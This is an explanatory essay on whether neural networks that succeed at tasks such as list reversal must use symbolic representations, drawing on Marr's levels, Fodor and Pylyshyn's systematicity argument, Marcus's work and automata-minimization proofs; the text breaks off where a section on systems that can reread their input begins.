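# Can a task's demands show that a neural network uses symbolic representations?

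## What does it mean to say that a neural network uses symbols?

Artificial neural networks compute with lists of numbers. Logic, grammar and ordinary computer programs work on symbols, which are discrete items, such as letters, words or variables, that rules combine and rearrange. Researchers long modelled language, mathematics and reasoning with symbols, but neural networks now lead in many of these areas. Some people argue that a network that does well in these areas must be using symbols internally, at some level of abstraction. Whether that follows depends on what "using symbols" means, and people mean quite different things by it.

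In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of a network to reverse lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. All ten scored 100% on lists that had not appeared in training. Midway through the task, each network holds only a row of numbers, with no letter Q or "first place" label in it. Since the network still gives the right answer, the numbers must encode both which letters it received and the position of each. The perfect scores alone don't settle whether such a network uses symbols for letters and positions.

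### Inside the network

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number called its activation, and each connection has a strength called its weight. One unit's contribution to another is its activation times the weight between them, as Smolensky (1988) explains in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (connectionism is the older name for the use of such networks as models of the mind). For example, an activation of 0.5 and a weight of −2 give a contribution of −1. Each unit uses a simple formula to turn the contributions it receives into its own activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs, and Smolensky compares the finished weights to the program in a conventional computer.

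A neural network has hidden units between its input and output units. Training alone determines what values, or activations, these units take. An internal vector is a list of the activations of a group of hidden units. A representation is an internal vector that carries information about something and is used in later processing. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units carries the information, and each unit helps represent many things.

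The reversal network has an encoder, which turns the input into an internal vector, and a decoder, which produces the output from that vector. Both are recurrent networks, which handle one item at a time and update the same vector at each step. After the encoder has processed Z, a single vector has to hold everything the decoder will need about Q, M and Z.

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, keep one vector for each input item and use a mechanism called attention to draw information from any input position. A Transformer reversing Q M Z can get its first output letter from the third position, so each of its vectors may need to hold only one letter. The recurrent network is the more revealing case because it must store several letters and their order in a single vector.

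### Which level of abstraction?

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the representations it works on, and the implementation level concerns how these are physically realized. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, introduce the levels with Marr's example of bird flight, in which aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it.

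At the computational level, reversing a list of n items means that the item in place i must end up in place n + 1 − i. Q therefore goes from place 1 to place 3, and M stays where it was. Many procedures can do this. One stacks the letters and takes them off from the top, another counts backwards from the end, and a third looks up the whole list in an enormous table of answers. Each procedure could run on transistors, or on anything else that can carry out its steps.

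"Some level of abstraction" can mean the computational level or the algorithmic level. If it means the computational level, the claim is very weak, because the one-line rule is true of anything that reverses lists, including the table of answers. If it means the algorithmic level, the claim is about how this particular system works, and it could be false. Griffiths and colleagues warn against confusing the two readings. Formal logic, for instance, may describe the ideal solution to a problem, or it may be a hypothesis about the steps a mind takes. They think that symbolic systems belong at the computational level, and that neural networks increasingly account for the algorithmic level without such systems.

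Even specialists discussing the same argument put networks on different levels. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks at best implement a symbolic architecture. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) treats this as an attempt to place networks at the implementation level, where psychologists might feel free to ignore them. *The Mode of Computing* (2019) instead diagrams the position with symbols at the top level and networks at the middle, algorithmic level.

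### What people have meant by "symbolic"

The word "symbol" causes as much trouble as the levels do. In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) reviewed the criteria used by researchers on language-processing networks and found that these criteria did not define a single concept.

Discreteness, human readability and hand-written rules do not distinguish symbolic computation from other kinds. A letter is either Q or M, whereas activations vary continuously. But early networks such as the classical perceptron could use discrete values without manipulating symbols, and symbolic computation can in principle run on continuous quantities. People can interpret some features of plainly associative models, and a symbolic computation could be too complicated for anyone to follow. Whether a person wrote the rules by hand concerns the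 origin of a computation and does not determine its kind.

Smolensky separates two senses of "symbol". Something can be a symbol semantically, by referring to an object, or syntactically, by being what symbol manipulation operates on. The dispute over list reversal concerns the syntactic sense, since a program that reverses Q M Z manipulates symbols whether or not the letters stand for anything. Other definitions depend on meaning. In the tradition of the philosopher Charles Peirce, a symbol is a sign that convention ties to what it stands for. Some people apply the word to anything that has an interpretation, but then every informative activation is a symbol and there is nothing to dispute.

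Some researchers instead judge by behaviour, and count a model as symbolic if it handles material that was not in its training data. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues see no reason why a non-symbolic model could not do this. If the vector for an unfamiliar letter resembles the vectors for familiar ones, a network may treat the letter correctly because of that resemblance, without using a general rule. The criterion can also exclude models that are symbolic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), though it defends the 1988 argument, grants that one can contrive a symbolic system that blocks some combinations of its own symbols, and such a system would generalize badly.

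A related mistake is to infer that a network uses symbols because its data contains them. Some researchers trained a Transformer on equations containing variables and took its success as a sign of symbolic computation. The equations show that there are symbols in the input and output, but whether the network uses symbols to get from one to the other remains an open question. The same is true of a network that receives and returns letters.

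Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that most of these criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that they pick out a family resemblance at best. They keep two. The architectural criterion is that a symbolic system has a memory and a separate processor that reads from it and writes to it, like the tape and head of a Turing machine. The other concerns abstract rules, which mention no particular input. For example, "map any input to itself" is abstract even in a system that only recognizes a and b, unlike "map a to a and b to b".

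A machine can have a good memory without having abstract rules, because it may store only input-specific rules. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues nonetheless connect the two, building on the cognitive scientists Randy Gallistel and Adam King, who hold that a network's internal states are thoroughly entangled. They reason that an entangled system cannot keep an abstract rule separate from its current input. This seems too quick. A network's weights stay fixed from one list to the next while its activations change, which is already a kind of separation. Information can also be separable even when the units are not. McCoy and colleagues could alter every number in a reversal network's vector and nearly always change only the letter they intended.

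### Five claims

Most of what people want from the word fits into five claims of rising strength:

1. A symbolic rule describes the task.
2. The network's states make every distinction the rule needs.
3. The states consist of items bound to positions in one uniform way.
4. The network's behaviour depends on those parts.
5. Discrete symbols sit in a memory that a separate process reads and writes.

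Claim 1 is true of list reversal before anyone builds a network. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, illustrates how little this implies with a thermostat, which obeys the rule "if the temperature is below the set point, turn the furnace on; otherwise turn it off". The rule predicts the device's behaviour accurately, but the device contains no stored rule and nothing to interpret one. A network with a single unit can do the same job, because a straight line separates "on" from "off" on a graph of temperature against set point. Inferring what is inside a network from such a description requires the further premise, spelled out by Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues, that the network would fail at the task without having internalized the rule.

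A network can also fail to satisfy claim 2 even though its task satisfies claim 1. Suppose its encoder discards middle letters, so that Q M Z and Q B Z produce the same vector. The rule for reversal still describes the task, but the decoder can't reliably reverse both lists from that vector.

Claim 2 requires only that different lists lead to different states wherever the answers differ. An arbitrary codebook would satisfy it, though training may be unlikely to produce one. For example, one could number the 17,576 possible three-letter lists from a 26-letter alphabet in random order, so that Q M Z is 4,051 and Q M B is 12,880. A decoder with the matching table would recover every list. But nothing in the number 4,051 corresponds to Q or to first place, and the codes for Q M Z and Q M B have no more in common than any other two.

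Claim 3 does exclude it. Researchers call the items fillers and the places they occupy roles, so in Q M Z the filler Q has the role "first". Claim 3 requires one code for Q wherever it stands, one code for "first" whichever letter stands there, and one way of binding the two. Tensor product representations, which multiply each filler vector by its role vector and add up the results, are a well-known way to do this. A network would fail Claim 3 if it had 78 unrelated codes, one for each pairing of 26 letters with three places, and added together the three it needed. Its states would have parts, but its code for Q in first place would be no more related to its code for Q in second place than to its code for Z in third. McCoy and colleagues treat such unanalysable pairs as an alternative to systematic binding.

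A network could also contain this kind of structure without using it. For example, an encoder's vector could contain both a filler-and-role code and a codebook number, while the decoder uses only the number. The vector would then have the structure claim 3 describes, but claim 4 would be false. McCoy and colleagues faced this problem when they trained a separate network to reconstruct whole sentences from the vectors that language models compute for the full stop. They acknowledge that the reconstruction alone does not show whether the language models use that information themselves. To support claim 4, one has to change part of the vector and observe the output. For example, if the code for "Z in third place" is replaced with the code for "U in third place", the reversal network should output U M Q.

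Claim 5 describes an ordinary computer program. It stores the letters in numbered cells and moves a pointer back from the last cell, copying each letter to the output. A network can satisfy claim 4 without containing anything like this. It may represent all three letters across the same units, so that no cell holds Q and no mechanism separate from the units fetches it.

Which claims hold also depends on what counts as the system. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that a Transformer copying or reversing a list acts as a processor, with the input and output as its external memory. Attention selects a position regardless of which letter is there, much as a processor reads a memory address, and the network then writes that letter to the output. Claim 5 could then hold for the whole pipeline even if the network alone has no such memory, and this would not settle whether claims 3 and 4 hold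 for the network's internal vectors. Each claim is therefore stronger than the one before it only if they are all about the same system.

### Three positions

Implementationalism is the view that a network can show symbol-like abilities only by implementing a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn held this view, and McCoy and colleagues also associate it with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Smolensky uses "implement" in a strict sense, meaning that the symbolic description is exact and complete at its own level, as a program in the language Lisp exactly describes the computer running it.

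According to eliminativism, networks explain those abilities without symbols, which are at best a rough description of what goes on. McCoy and colleagues trace this view to the neural network pioneers David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland. In a 2010 article, McClelland and his co-authors called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading".

Limitivism is Smolensky's own intermediate view, and McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, favour it today. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit, for instance as the number of units grows without bound or the overlap between stored vectors shrinks to zero, and that any real network realizes them only approximately. Smolensky compares symbols to Newtonian mechanics, which physicists need even though it is strictly false according to quantum theory.

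The middle position was hard to convey. Touretzky called Smolensky's paper a sort of "Eliminativist Manifesto", while another commentator read it as strongly implementational. Smolensky replied that both wrongly assumed that anyone who rejects one extreme must hold the other.

For list reversal, the three positions disagree mainly about the last three claims. An implementationalist expects an exact symbolic account of the network's workings, perhaps including claim 5. An eliminativist can accept claims 1 and 2 and expect nothing systematic beyond them. A limitivist expects claims 3 and 4 to hold approximately, without the numbered cells of claim 5. Implementationalism is the hardest of the three to test, because its supporters can say that any successful network must be implementing symbols. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) distinguishes that reply, which may predict nothing, from a version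 that predicts networks will succeed at combining familiar parts in new ways only if designers build symbolic mechanisms into them.

### What to look for inside a network

The answer matters in practice for interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks operate internally, because researchers must first choose what to analyse. They might study single units, directions in the space of vectors, attention heads (the components that carry out attention) or circuits of several components working together. McCoy and colleagues point out that even methods advertised as making few assumptions require this choice, and that the analysis will fail if the choice is wrong.

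If the reversal network uses a codebook, no part smaller than the whole vector means anything. If it has a separate code for every letter in every place, then for lists of up to six letters there are 156 codes to find, and knowing 155 of them doesn't help find the last. If claims 3 and 4 hold, 26 letter codes, six place codes and one way of combining them are enough to represent the same lists. A search for a single unit that stands for Q could fail in all three cases.

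## How is the need for symbols argued from the demands of a task?

One way to find out whether a network has a code for Q is to consider what the network can do and work out what it would have to represent to do it. This approach is older than examining the network's activations. Touretzky suggested in 1987 that thought and language are probably enough to impose a symbol-processing level on neural networks, provided the task is rich enough to need one. A network could handle simpler tasks by transforming one pattern into another. It is difficult to say which tasks are rich enough, and why.

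### The premise that carries the weight

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues reduce the inference to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rule R describes task T.
2. Model M succeeds at T.
3. M would fail at T without internalizing R.
4. Therefore, M has internalized R.

For list reversal, R is the rule that sends item i to place n + 1 − i, and the first premise is true by definition. Testing can establish the second premise, and the ten networks that McCoy and colleagues trained pass the test. The third premise is about what would happen to a network that had not internalized the rule. A test score can't establish this premise, because it measures only what the actual network did.

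The argument is valid, and the conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. If M would fail without R, and M does not fail, then M has R. The first premise only identifies the rule under discussion, so whether the argument is sound depends almost entirely on the third premise.

The third premise is false as a statement about all possible machines. A device could reverse every list of up to six letters by looking up the answer in a table of about 321 million entries, without calculating n + 1 − i. McCoy and colleagues' networks can't have relied on a table of their training lists, since they also reversed lists that were not in it. But a network with 156 unrelated codes, one for each letter in each place, could reverse new lists too.

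The third premise also depends on what "internalize" means, and stronger meanings make it harder to defend because M can succeed in more ways without satisfying them. If it means only that the network's states make the distinctions the rule needs (claim 2), the premise is easy to defend. If it means that the states have reusable parts on which the output depends (claims 3 and 4), the 156 codes are a counterexample. If it means that the network has a memory with a separate processor (claim 5), there are even more counterexamples.

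Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues think that research on language models often skips this step. They quote a paper that credits BERT, a language model from 2018, with "logical reasoning knowledge". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. A model that solves logic problems knows how to solve them. To conclude that it also knows the rules of logic, researchers have to assume that nothing else could produce its performance, but they know little about how well a model without the rules would do.

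### Three senses of "must"

People who say that a network "must" have internalized a rule may mean that it is logically impossible to do the task otherwise. Only a proof from the definition of the task could establish this, and a single counterexample, however impractical, refutes it. The table of 321 million answers refutes the strong claims about reversal. Proofs about reversal exist, but they concern which distinctions a system's states must make.

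They may instead mean that it is necessary for a certain kind of machine, such as a network of a given size that learns in a given way from given examples. The giant table no longer matters if the network is too small to hold it. A proof about all machines of that kind would support the claim. Training and examining many such networks would give weaker support. Either result would cover only that kind of machine, and may not hold for a different design or a different way of encoding the letters.

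They may instead mean that symbols are the best available explanation of the network's success. Other explanations remain possible, and a better one could overturn this claim at any time. The claim needs evidence that the rival explanations developed so far fail, and preferably some predictions, such as which errors the network will make, that only the symbolic account gets right.

None of the classic arguments for symbols shows that a task logically requires them. They rest on explanation or on the limits of particular machines, and some rest on both.

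### Symbols as the best explanation

Newell and Simon made the broadest of these arguments in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They proposed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, and called this the physical symbol system hypothesis. By "necessary" they meant that every system with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

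Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures built from symbols. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if it enables the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. Expressions persist until something changes them. Newell and Simon noted that such a system strongly resembles a general-purpose computer. The hypothesis therefore amounts to claim 5 with further conditions.

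The hypothesis starts from an equally demanding task feature, general intelligent action. This means behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. A network that only reverses lists does not behave this way, so the hypothesis, even if true, implies nothing about that network.

Newell and Simon called the hypothesis an empirical generalization, "not a theorem", and knew of no purely logical way to connect symbols with intelligence. Their evidence that symbols are necessary for intelligence came mostly from psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote symbolic programs to model their behaviour. They also cited the lack of specific competing hypotheses. Behaviourists and Gestalt psychologists had not shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent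 behaviour in complex tasks, and their theories were vague enough to be reinterpreted as theories of symbols.

This last piece of evidence is weaker now, because a trained neural network is a completely specified mechanism and networks do many of the tasks that once seemed to call for symbols. One can still argue that a network is a symbol system despite appearances, but doing so now takes evidence about the network itself.

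Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which leads researchers to look for germs although many diseases have other causes. The comparison fits their hypothesis badly, because they claimed that symbols are necessary for general intelligence, and a single generally intelligent system without symbols would refute that. The comparison would fit the weaker claim that symbols are the first thing to look for.

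Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975) starts from the idea that thinking is computation. A system that computes needs a medium for representing what it computes about, and Fodor concluded that the medium of thought is a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* classes his argument as abductive, meaning that it infers the best explanation. The best psychological theories of the time assumed a mental language, and Fodor took that as a good reason to believe in one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes another of his arguments, that a person can learn a spoken language only by already having an internal one.

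A medium need not be a language, though. The reversal network has a medium, the vector that passes from encoder to decoder, but this establishes only claim 2. Fodor defended a much stronger hypothesis. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as a system of representations with a combinatorial syntax, in which mental operations depend only on syntactic properties. That corresponds to claims 3 and 4, which the need for a medium does not establish by itself.

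*Does Connectionism undermine Fodor's Language of Thought Hypothesis?* calls one of Fodor's arguments the "only game in town" argument and distinguishes the hypothesis from the arguments for it. If a rival theory appears, the argument loses its force, but the hypothesis may still be true. Likewise, a reversal network may use symbols even if its success at reversal is a poor reason for thinking so.

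In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn later argued from a more specific feature, which they called systematicity. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". This would be surprising if people learned a language the way one learns a phrase book, because one can learn any page of a phrase book without the others. One would expect it if the mental representations behind the two sentences have the same parts and differ only in arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the argument to reasoning. Anyone who infers "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went to the store" also infers it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store".

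Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind has what they called a Classical architecture, in which complex representations literally contain simpler ones and mental processes respond to that structure. For example, a machine might write the first part of any expression of the form "P&Q" that appears on its tape. Given "A&B", it writes "A", which the expression contains. A simple network might instead have a node labeled "A&B" connected to another labeled "A". Only the first node's label has parts, not the node itself, and the network would run the same way with any other labels. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing for claims 3 and 4. They left open whether a separate executive operates on the symbols, so they did not mean systematicity to establish claim 5.

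Their criticism of one alternative applies directly to list reversal. A network might represent John's loving the girl with unanalysable features such as "John-agent" and "the-girl-patient". The feature "John-agent" is then no more related to "John-patient" than to any other feature, so the features don't explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The 156 separate codes for letters in places have the same defect.

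Fodor and Pylyshyn considered the reply that one could build networks that always have both features. They answered that a theory also has to explain what ensures this, and that Classical architecture was the only mechanism known to produce pervasive systematicity. This is an appeal to the best explanation, but a reversal network's systematicity has an obvious rival explanation in its training data. If the training lists contain every letter in every place, a network can learn all 156 codes separately and reverse Q M Z and Z M Q equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to keep Q out of third place during training and then test the network on lists with Q there. A shared code for Q would help the network reverse those lists, and separate codes would not.

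Some psychological evidence supports the premise that people are systematic. The study *Systematicity* reported data in which people generalized from structure alone. In its simulations, two common kinds of network did not generalize to the same degree, but networks based on tensor products overcame this limitation. If tensor networks are not Classical, then Classical architecture is no longer the only mechanism available to explain such generalization.

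*Systematicity redux* sets out the usual response as a dilemma. Networks that can't explain systematicity are inadequate as a theory of the mind, and networks that explain it by implementing a language of thought are not an alternative to it. The dilemma holds only if there is no third option, and Smolensky answered that tensor product networks provide one.

### What networks can store and learn

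Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity. People can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences with a finite brain, so they must build their representations from reusable parts. People also need a memory that can grow without changing the program. Adding tape to a Turing machine leaves its rules unchanged, but adding units to a network alters its connections and hence what it computes. Unlike the argument from systematicity, this one does point towards claim 5, and it relies on a limit of a particular kind of machine.

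The argument's weakness is its claim that people have an unlimited capacity "in principle". Rumelhart and McClelland denied this, and gave as an example the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that limited memory explains such failures, and that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which is also recursive. But they accepted that an opponent could reject the idealization, so they preferred to rest their case on systematicity. The same problem arises with list reversal. The rule covers lists of any length, but nobody has seen a network reverse them all. If we attribute a network's failure on long lists merely to limited memory, we assume the unlimited ability that was supposed to be the evidence.

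Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, started from people's ability to apply a rule to things they have never encountered. Someone who hears the new name Dweezil as the subject of a sentence can immediately use it as an object. Marcus explained this ability by rules over variables. Such rules work like a computer's copy instruction, which copies whatever a register holds, even a pattern of bits the machine has never held before. Marcus argued for a representation that keeps a variable distinct from its current value, and for operations that work on any value. This amounts to claims 3 and 4, and to claim 5 if the variables are registers.

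One of his examples pairs each of fifteen five-digit binary patterns with itself, and all fifteen end in 0. When he informally asked people about 11111, they expected it to be paired with itself too. The networks most popular at the time can't learn to give that answer from these examples. Back-propagation, the standard training method, changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit that sends a signal through it. Since the last input unit is always 0, its outgoing weights stay at their random starting values. The last output unit learns only to stay off.

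Marcus specified that this is a limit on learning. Weights that would copy 11111 exist, but training on those examples doesn't find them. His "must" therefore applies to networks of two common designs that learn by back-propagation and receive an input feature with a value absent from training. He called such inputs outside the training space. What counts as outside depends on how the input is encoded. Suppose no training list has Q in third place. If a network has a separate set of input units for each place, the unit for Q in third place has never been active, so a list with Q there is outside its training space. A recurrent network that reads every letter through the same units has already received Q through them, so the same list is inside its training space.

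Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, agree that the limit Marcus found holds for inputs in which each number stands for one item or property, and they give a mathematical argument for it. But they found that networks could extend sameness to entirely new items when each item's vector was random or learned on another task, so the limit does not apply to neural networks in general.

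Gallistel and King reach the strongest conclusion in their 2010 book. As Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues present it, a system needs a memory separate from its processor if it has to keep a value intact while everything else in the system changes, and then find the value by its address, whatever the value is (claim 5). Gallistel and King did not think that neural networks, with their entangled states, could meet this requirement. Anyone who accepts their account of memory and then sees a network reverse lists must conclude either that the network has such a memory or that reversal doesn't need one.

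Reversing a list may well not require a memory separate from the processor. The network has to retain Q while it reads M and Z, but any state that distinguishes the lists does that. Addresses aren't necessary either, because a stack gives access only to the item added last, which is always the right one for this task. A task in which a later question determines which item the system must return would make a better case for addresses. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues add that training might produce a division between memory and processor inside a network, and that this can't be ruled out by theory alone.

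### Bees, newborns and the charge of circularity

Psychologists have also inferred symbols from the success of animals and infants, often on tasks that require recognizing whether two things are the same. Geiger and colleagues object that newborns are sensitive to sameness and that bees learn it from a small set of training trials. If success on these tasks proves that a learner has symbols, then newborns and bees have them, and the theory can't explain why some of the tasks are much harder than others. For example, among apes, only those with extensive language experience or special training can match a pair AA to a new pair BB, and preschool children struggle with a similar task.

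The complaint about bees is the weaker of the two, because Fodor and Pylyshyn would have accepted the result. They were prepared to bet that the minds of most animals are systematic, and they thought it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. The complaint about difficulty is more serious, because if the bee and the struggling child both have symbols, having symbols can't be what distinguishes them.

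A defender can reply that a learner may have symbols but struggle to use them under pressure, just as Fodor and Pylyshyn separated knowledge of grammar from the memory needed to apply it. To match AA to BB, a learner has to judge each pair and then compare the two judgements. That takes more steps than judging one pair, so a symbolic account can predict that it will be harder. But Geiger and colleagues also point to animals that need hundreds or even tens of thousands of trials, do better after more varied training, and never become perfect. The extra steps do not explain these facts, so the defender would also need a testable theory of how animals learn the rule. Without one, the defender could count any success as evidence of symbols and attribute any failure to a shortage of resources.

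Geiger and colleagues trained networks that had no built-in operation for testing equality. The networks' success counts against the view that a network needs such an operation from the start. It doesn't refute the third premise, because training may have produced something equivalent. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues offer what they see as a non-symbolic explanation of how a network might manage without a rule. Suppose one item has the vector (0, 1) and another has (1, 0). A network that compares vectors number by number matches 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 when it compares the first item with itself. It makes the same two matches for the second item, so what it learned from one carries over to the other. A defender could answer that "compare the numbers in each position" is itself a rule that mentions no particular item.

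More test scores would not settle that disagreement. Marcus proposed a stricter standard, under which a network implements a symbolic model only if the two correspond systematically in both their predictions and their internal states. The symbolic model must also be reasonable, because one can write a program to simulate any network. Under this standard, the defender can avoid circular reasoning about list reversal by naming a particular symbolic procedure, such as a stack or a set of numbered places, and working out which states the network should pass through between reading Q M Z and producing Z M Q.

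## What must any system that reverses lists contain?

A stack and a set of numbered places go through different states when reversing Q M Z to Z M Q. But some facts hold for every way of reversing a list, and we can prove them without looking inside the system. The proof's requirements for the system's internal state depend on whether the system can reread its input.

### Why two lists cannot share a state

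Suppose an encoder reads a whole list x and ends in an internal state E(x), and a decoder produces the output D(E(x)) from that state alone. The system is correct if D(E(x)) is the reverse of x for every list x.

1. Take two lists x and y, and suppose that they lead to the same state, so that E(x) = E(y).
2. The decoder receives nothing except the state, so it gives the same output for both lists: D(E(x)) = D(E(y)).
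3. Because the system is correct, this output is the reverse of x and also the reverse of y. The two reversed lists are therefore identical.
4. Reversing a list twice restores it, so x and y are the same list.

Different lists must therefore lead to different states. Mathematicians call an encoder with this property injective. The proof doesn't depend on what the states consist of, so it applies to rows of activations as well as numbered cells.

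There are 26⁶ = 308,915,776 lists of six letters, so a correct system needs at least that many states. Choosing among N possibilities takes log₂ N bits, which is about 4.7 bits for each letter and 28.2 bits for all six. If the lists may have any length from one to six, there are 321,272,406 of them, and the total is about 28.3 bits.

A system with fewer states than there are lists must make mistakes. Each state can yield the right answer for only one list, so a system with S states gets at most S lists right. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this limit for copying in *Repeat After Me*, and their argument also applies to reversal. With 28 bits, a system could reverse at most 87% of the six-letter lists, and with 20 bits at most 0.34%. Letting the decoder guess at random doesn't raise these limits on average accuracy, because the probabilities of its different answers from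 any one state add up to at most one.

The limit applies to the state; Jelassi and colleagues don't limit the number of weights. However much a network stores in its weights, information about which list has just arrived must still pass through the state.

This demand is easy to meet for six letters, though. A single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible settings, so one unit could in principle hold the whole list. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a thousand such numbers can store at least 2,000 words or word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000. They add that a network with enough room may still fail to learn to use it. A lack of space therefore can't force a reversal network to organize its state in any particular way.

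### Which tasks demand which distinctions?

The proof uses only one fact about reversal, that the answer determines the original list. This is also true of copying and interleaving, so both require the same distinctions as reversal. Interleaving, another task that McCoy and colleagues gave their networks, takes letters alternately from the two ends of the list, turning Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. A state that is sufficient for one of these three tasks contains enough information for the other two, although a decoder trained on one task could not perform another.

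In any task, two lists can share a state if and only if they require the same answer. Sorting Q M Z and Z M Q alphabetically gives M Q Z in both cases, so the two lists can share a state. For the same reason, all 720 orders of six different letters can share one. A sorting system needs to store only which letters occur and how often, so for lists of six letters from a 26-letter alphabet, with repeats allowed, it must distinguish 736,281 combinations.

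| Task | Answer for Q M Z | Cases to separate, for six letters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | Z M Q | 308,915,776 | 28.2 |
| Copying | Q M Z | 308,915,776 | 28.2 |
| Sorting | M Q Z | 736,281 | 19.5 |
| Giving the first letter | Q | 26 | 4.7 |

These are minimums, so a sorting system may well keep the order of the letters, but it can sort without it. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) trained one-layer Transformers to sort, and the models spread their attention fairly evenly over the list, apparently to count how often each letter occurred. Success at reversal, unlike success at sorting, therefore shows that the system's state has preserved the order of the letters.

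### The minimal machine

The same reasoning applies while a system is still reading. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked it out for machines that read a string and answer yes or no. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if every way of continuing them leads to the same answer. A machine must store which group of equivalent beginnings it has read, but nothing more, so the smallest possible machine has exactly one state for each group.

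A machine that reads a binary number from left to right and outputs whether it is divisible by 3 needs only three states, one for each possible remainder. The beginnings 10 and 101 stand for two and five, which both leave a remainder of 2. Appending the digit 1 to each gives five and eleven, which also leave the same remainder as each other, and this holds whatever digits are appended to both.

Any correct machine can be reduced to the smallest one by removing the states that no input reaches, then merging states that give the same output for every continuation of the input. The result is always the same machine, apart from the names of its states. Colcombet and Petrişan (2017) write in *Automata Minimization* that the minimal automaton "divides any other automaton" for the same problem, which means that the reachable states of any correct machine can be mapped onto the states of the minimal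 one. The map also preserves transitions. If the digit 1 takes the larger machine from state s to state t, it takes the minimal machine from the counterpart of s to the counterpart of t.

Two machines that produce strings may compute the same function but have states that do not match, because one writes each letter as early as possible and the other writes some letters later. Christian Choffrut solved this problem for machines that read once from left to right by having each machine write output as soon as it is certain, before comparing their states. *Logical and Algebraic Characterizations of Rational Transductions* (2017) describes the resulting machine as minimal in a stronger sense than having the fewest states, because it groups the beginnings of inputs at least as coarsely as any other machine for the same function. Gerdjikov and Mihov (2017), in *Myhill-Nerode Relation for Sequentiable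 Structures*, extended the theory to other kinds of output and proved that a function with n groups of equivalent beginnings needs no more than n states. Bianchini and Puppis (2026), in *Minimization of streaming transducers*, gave general conditions under which machines that build up their output in memory have a minimal version.

The reversal encoder avoids the timing problem because it writes nothing. The list might end at any point, and each beginning would then require a different answer. For example, the answer would be M Q after Q M, but B Q after Q B. No two beginnings are therefore equivalent, so the minimal encoder has one state for each list it may have read so far, or 321,272,407 states including the one for the empty list. Reading Z moves it from the state for Q M to the state for Q M Z.

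It follows that every correct encoder maps onto a machine that adds symbols to a list. One can label whatever state the encoder is in after Q M Z as "Q M Z", and injectivity ensures that no state receives two labels. Under these labels, the encoder appends one letter at a time. If "symbolic at some level of abstraction" means only that such a description exists, then nearly every system that reverses lists is symbolic. The guarantee is complete only if the whole list passes through one state and the system reverses every list correctly. McCoy and colleagues tested each of their networks on 5,000 lists, so the proof strictly covers only the lists that a network is known to reverse.

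But whoever describes the machine chooses the labels. The theory determines the minimal machine except for the names of its states, so "state 4,051" is as good a name as "Q M Z", and the state has no part that corresponds to the Q in its label. The map from a network's vectors to these labels may be a list of 321 million entries that follow no pattern. To test a symbolic description of a real network, researchers therefore have to limit how freely they match its states to symbols.

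Bianchini and Puppis explain that certain patterns in the minimal machine must also appear in every other machine for the same task. In the minimal machine for divisibility by 3, for instance, reading a 1 swaps remainder 0 with remainder 1, so every machine for this task must keep changing state as it reads 1, 11, 111 and so on. Such patterns concern the order in which states follow one another. They don't show whether the system has one code for Q that it reuses in every place, because that depends on how the states are built. Two machines can pass through matching states while building them differently.

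The theory is equally unhelpful about memory cells. Bianchini and Puppis note that their minimal machines have the fewest control states but not always the fewest registers, and that it is difficult even to define a register for every kind of machine. The minimal machine therefore doesn't establish claim 5, which posits a separate memory and processor.

### Machines that can look at the list again

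So far the decoder has worked only from the final state. If a system can go back to the list, what its state must contain changes, sometimes drastically.

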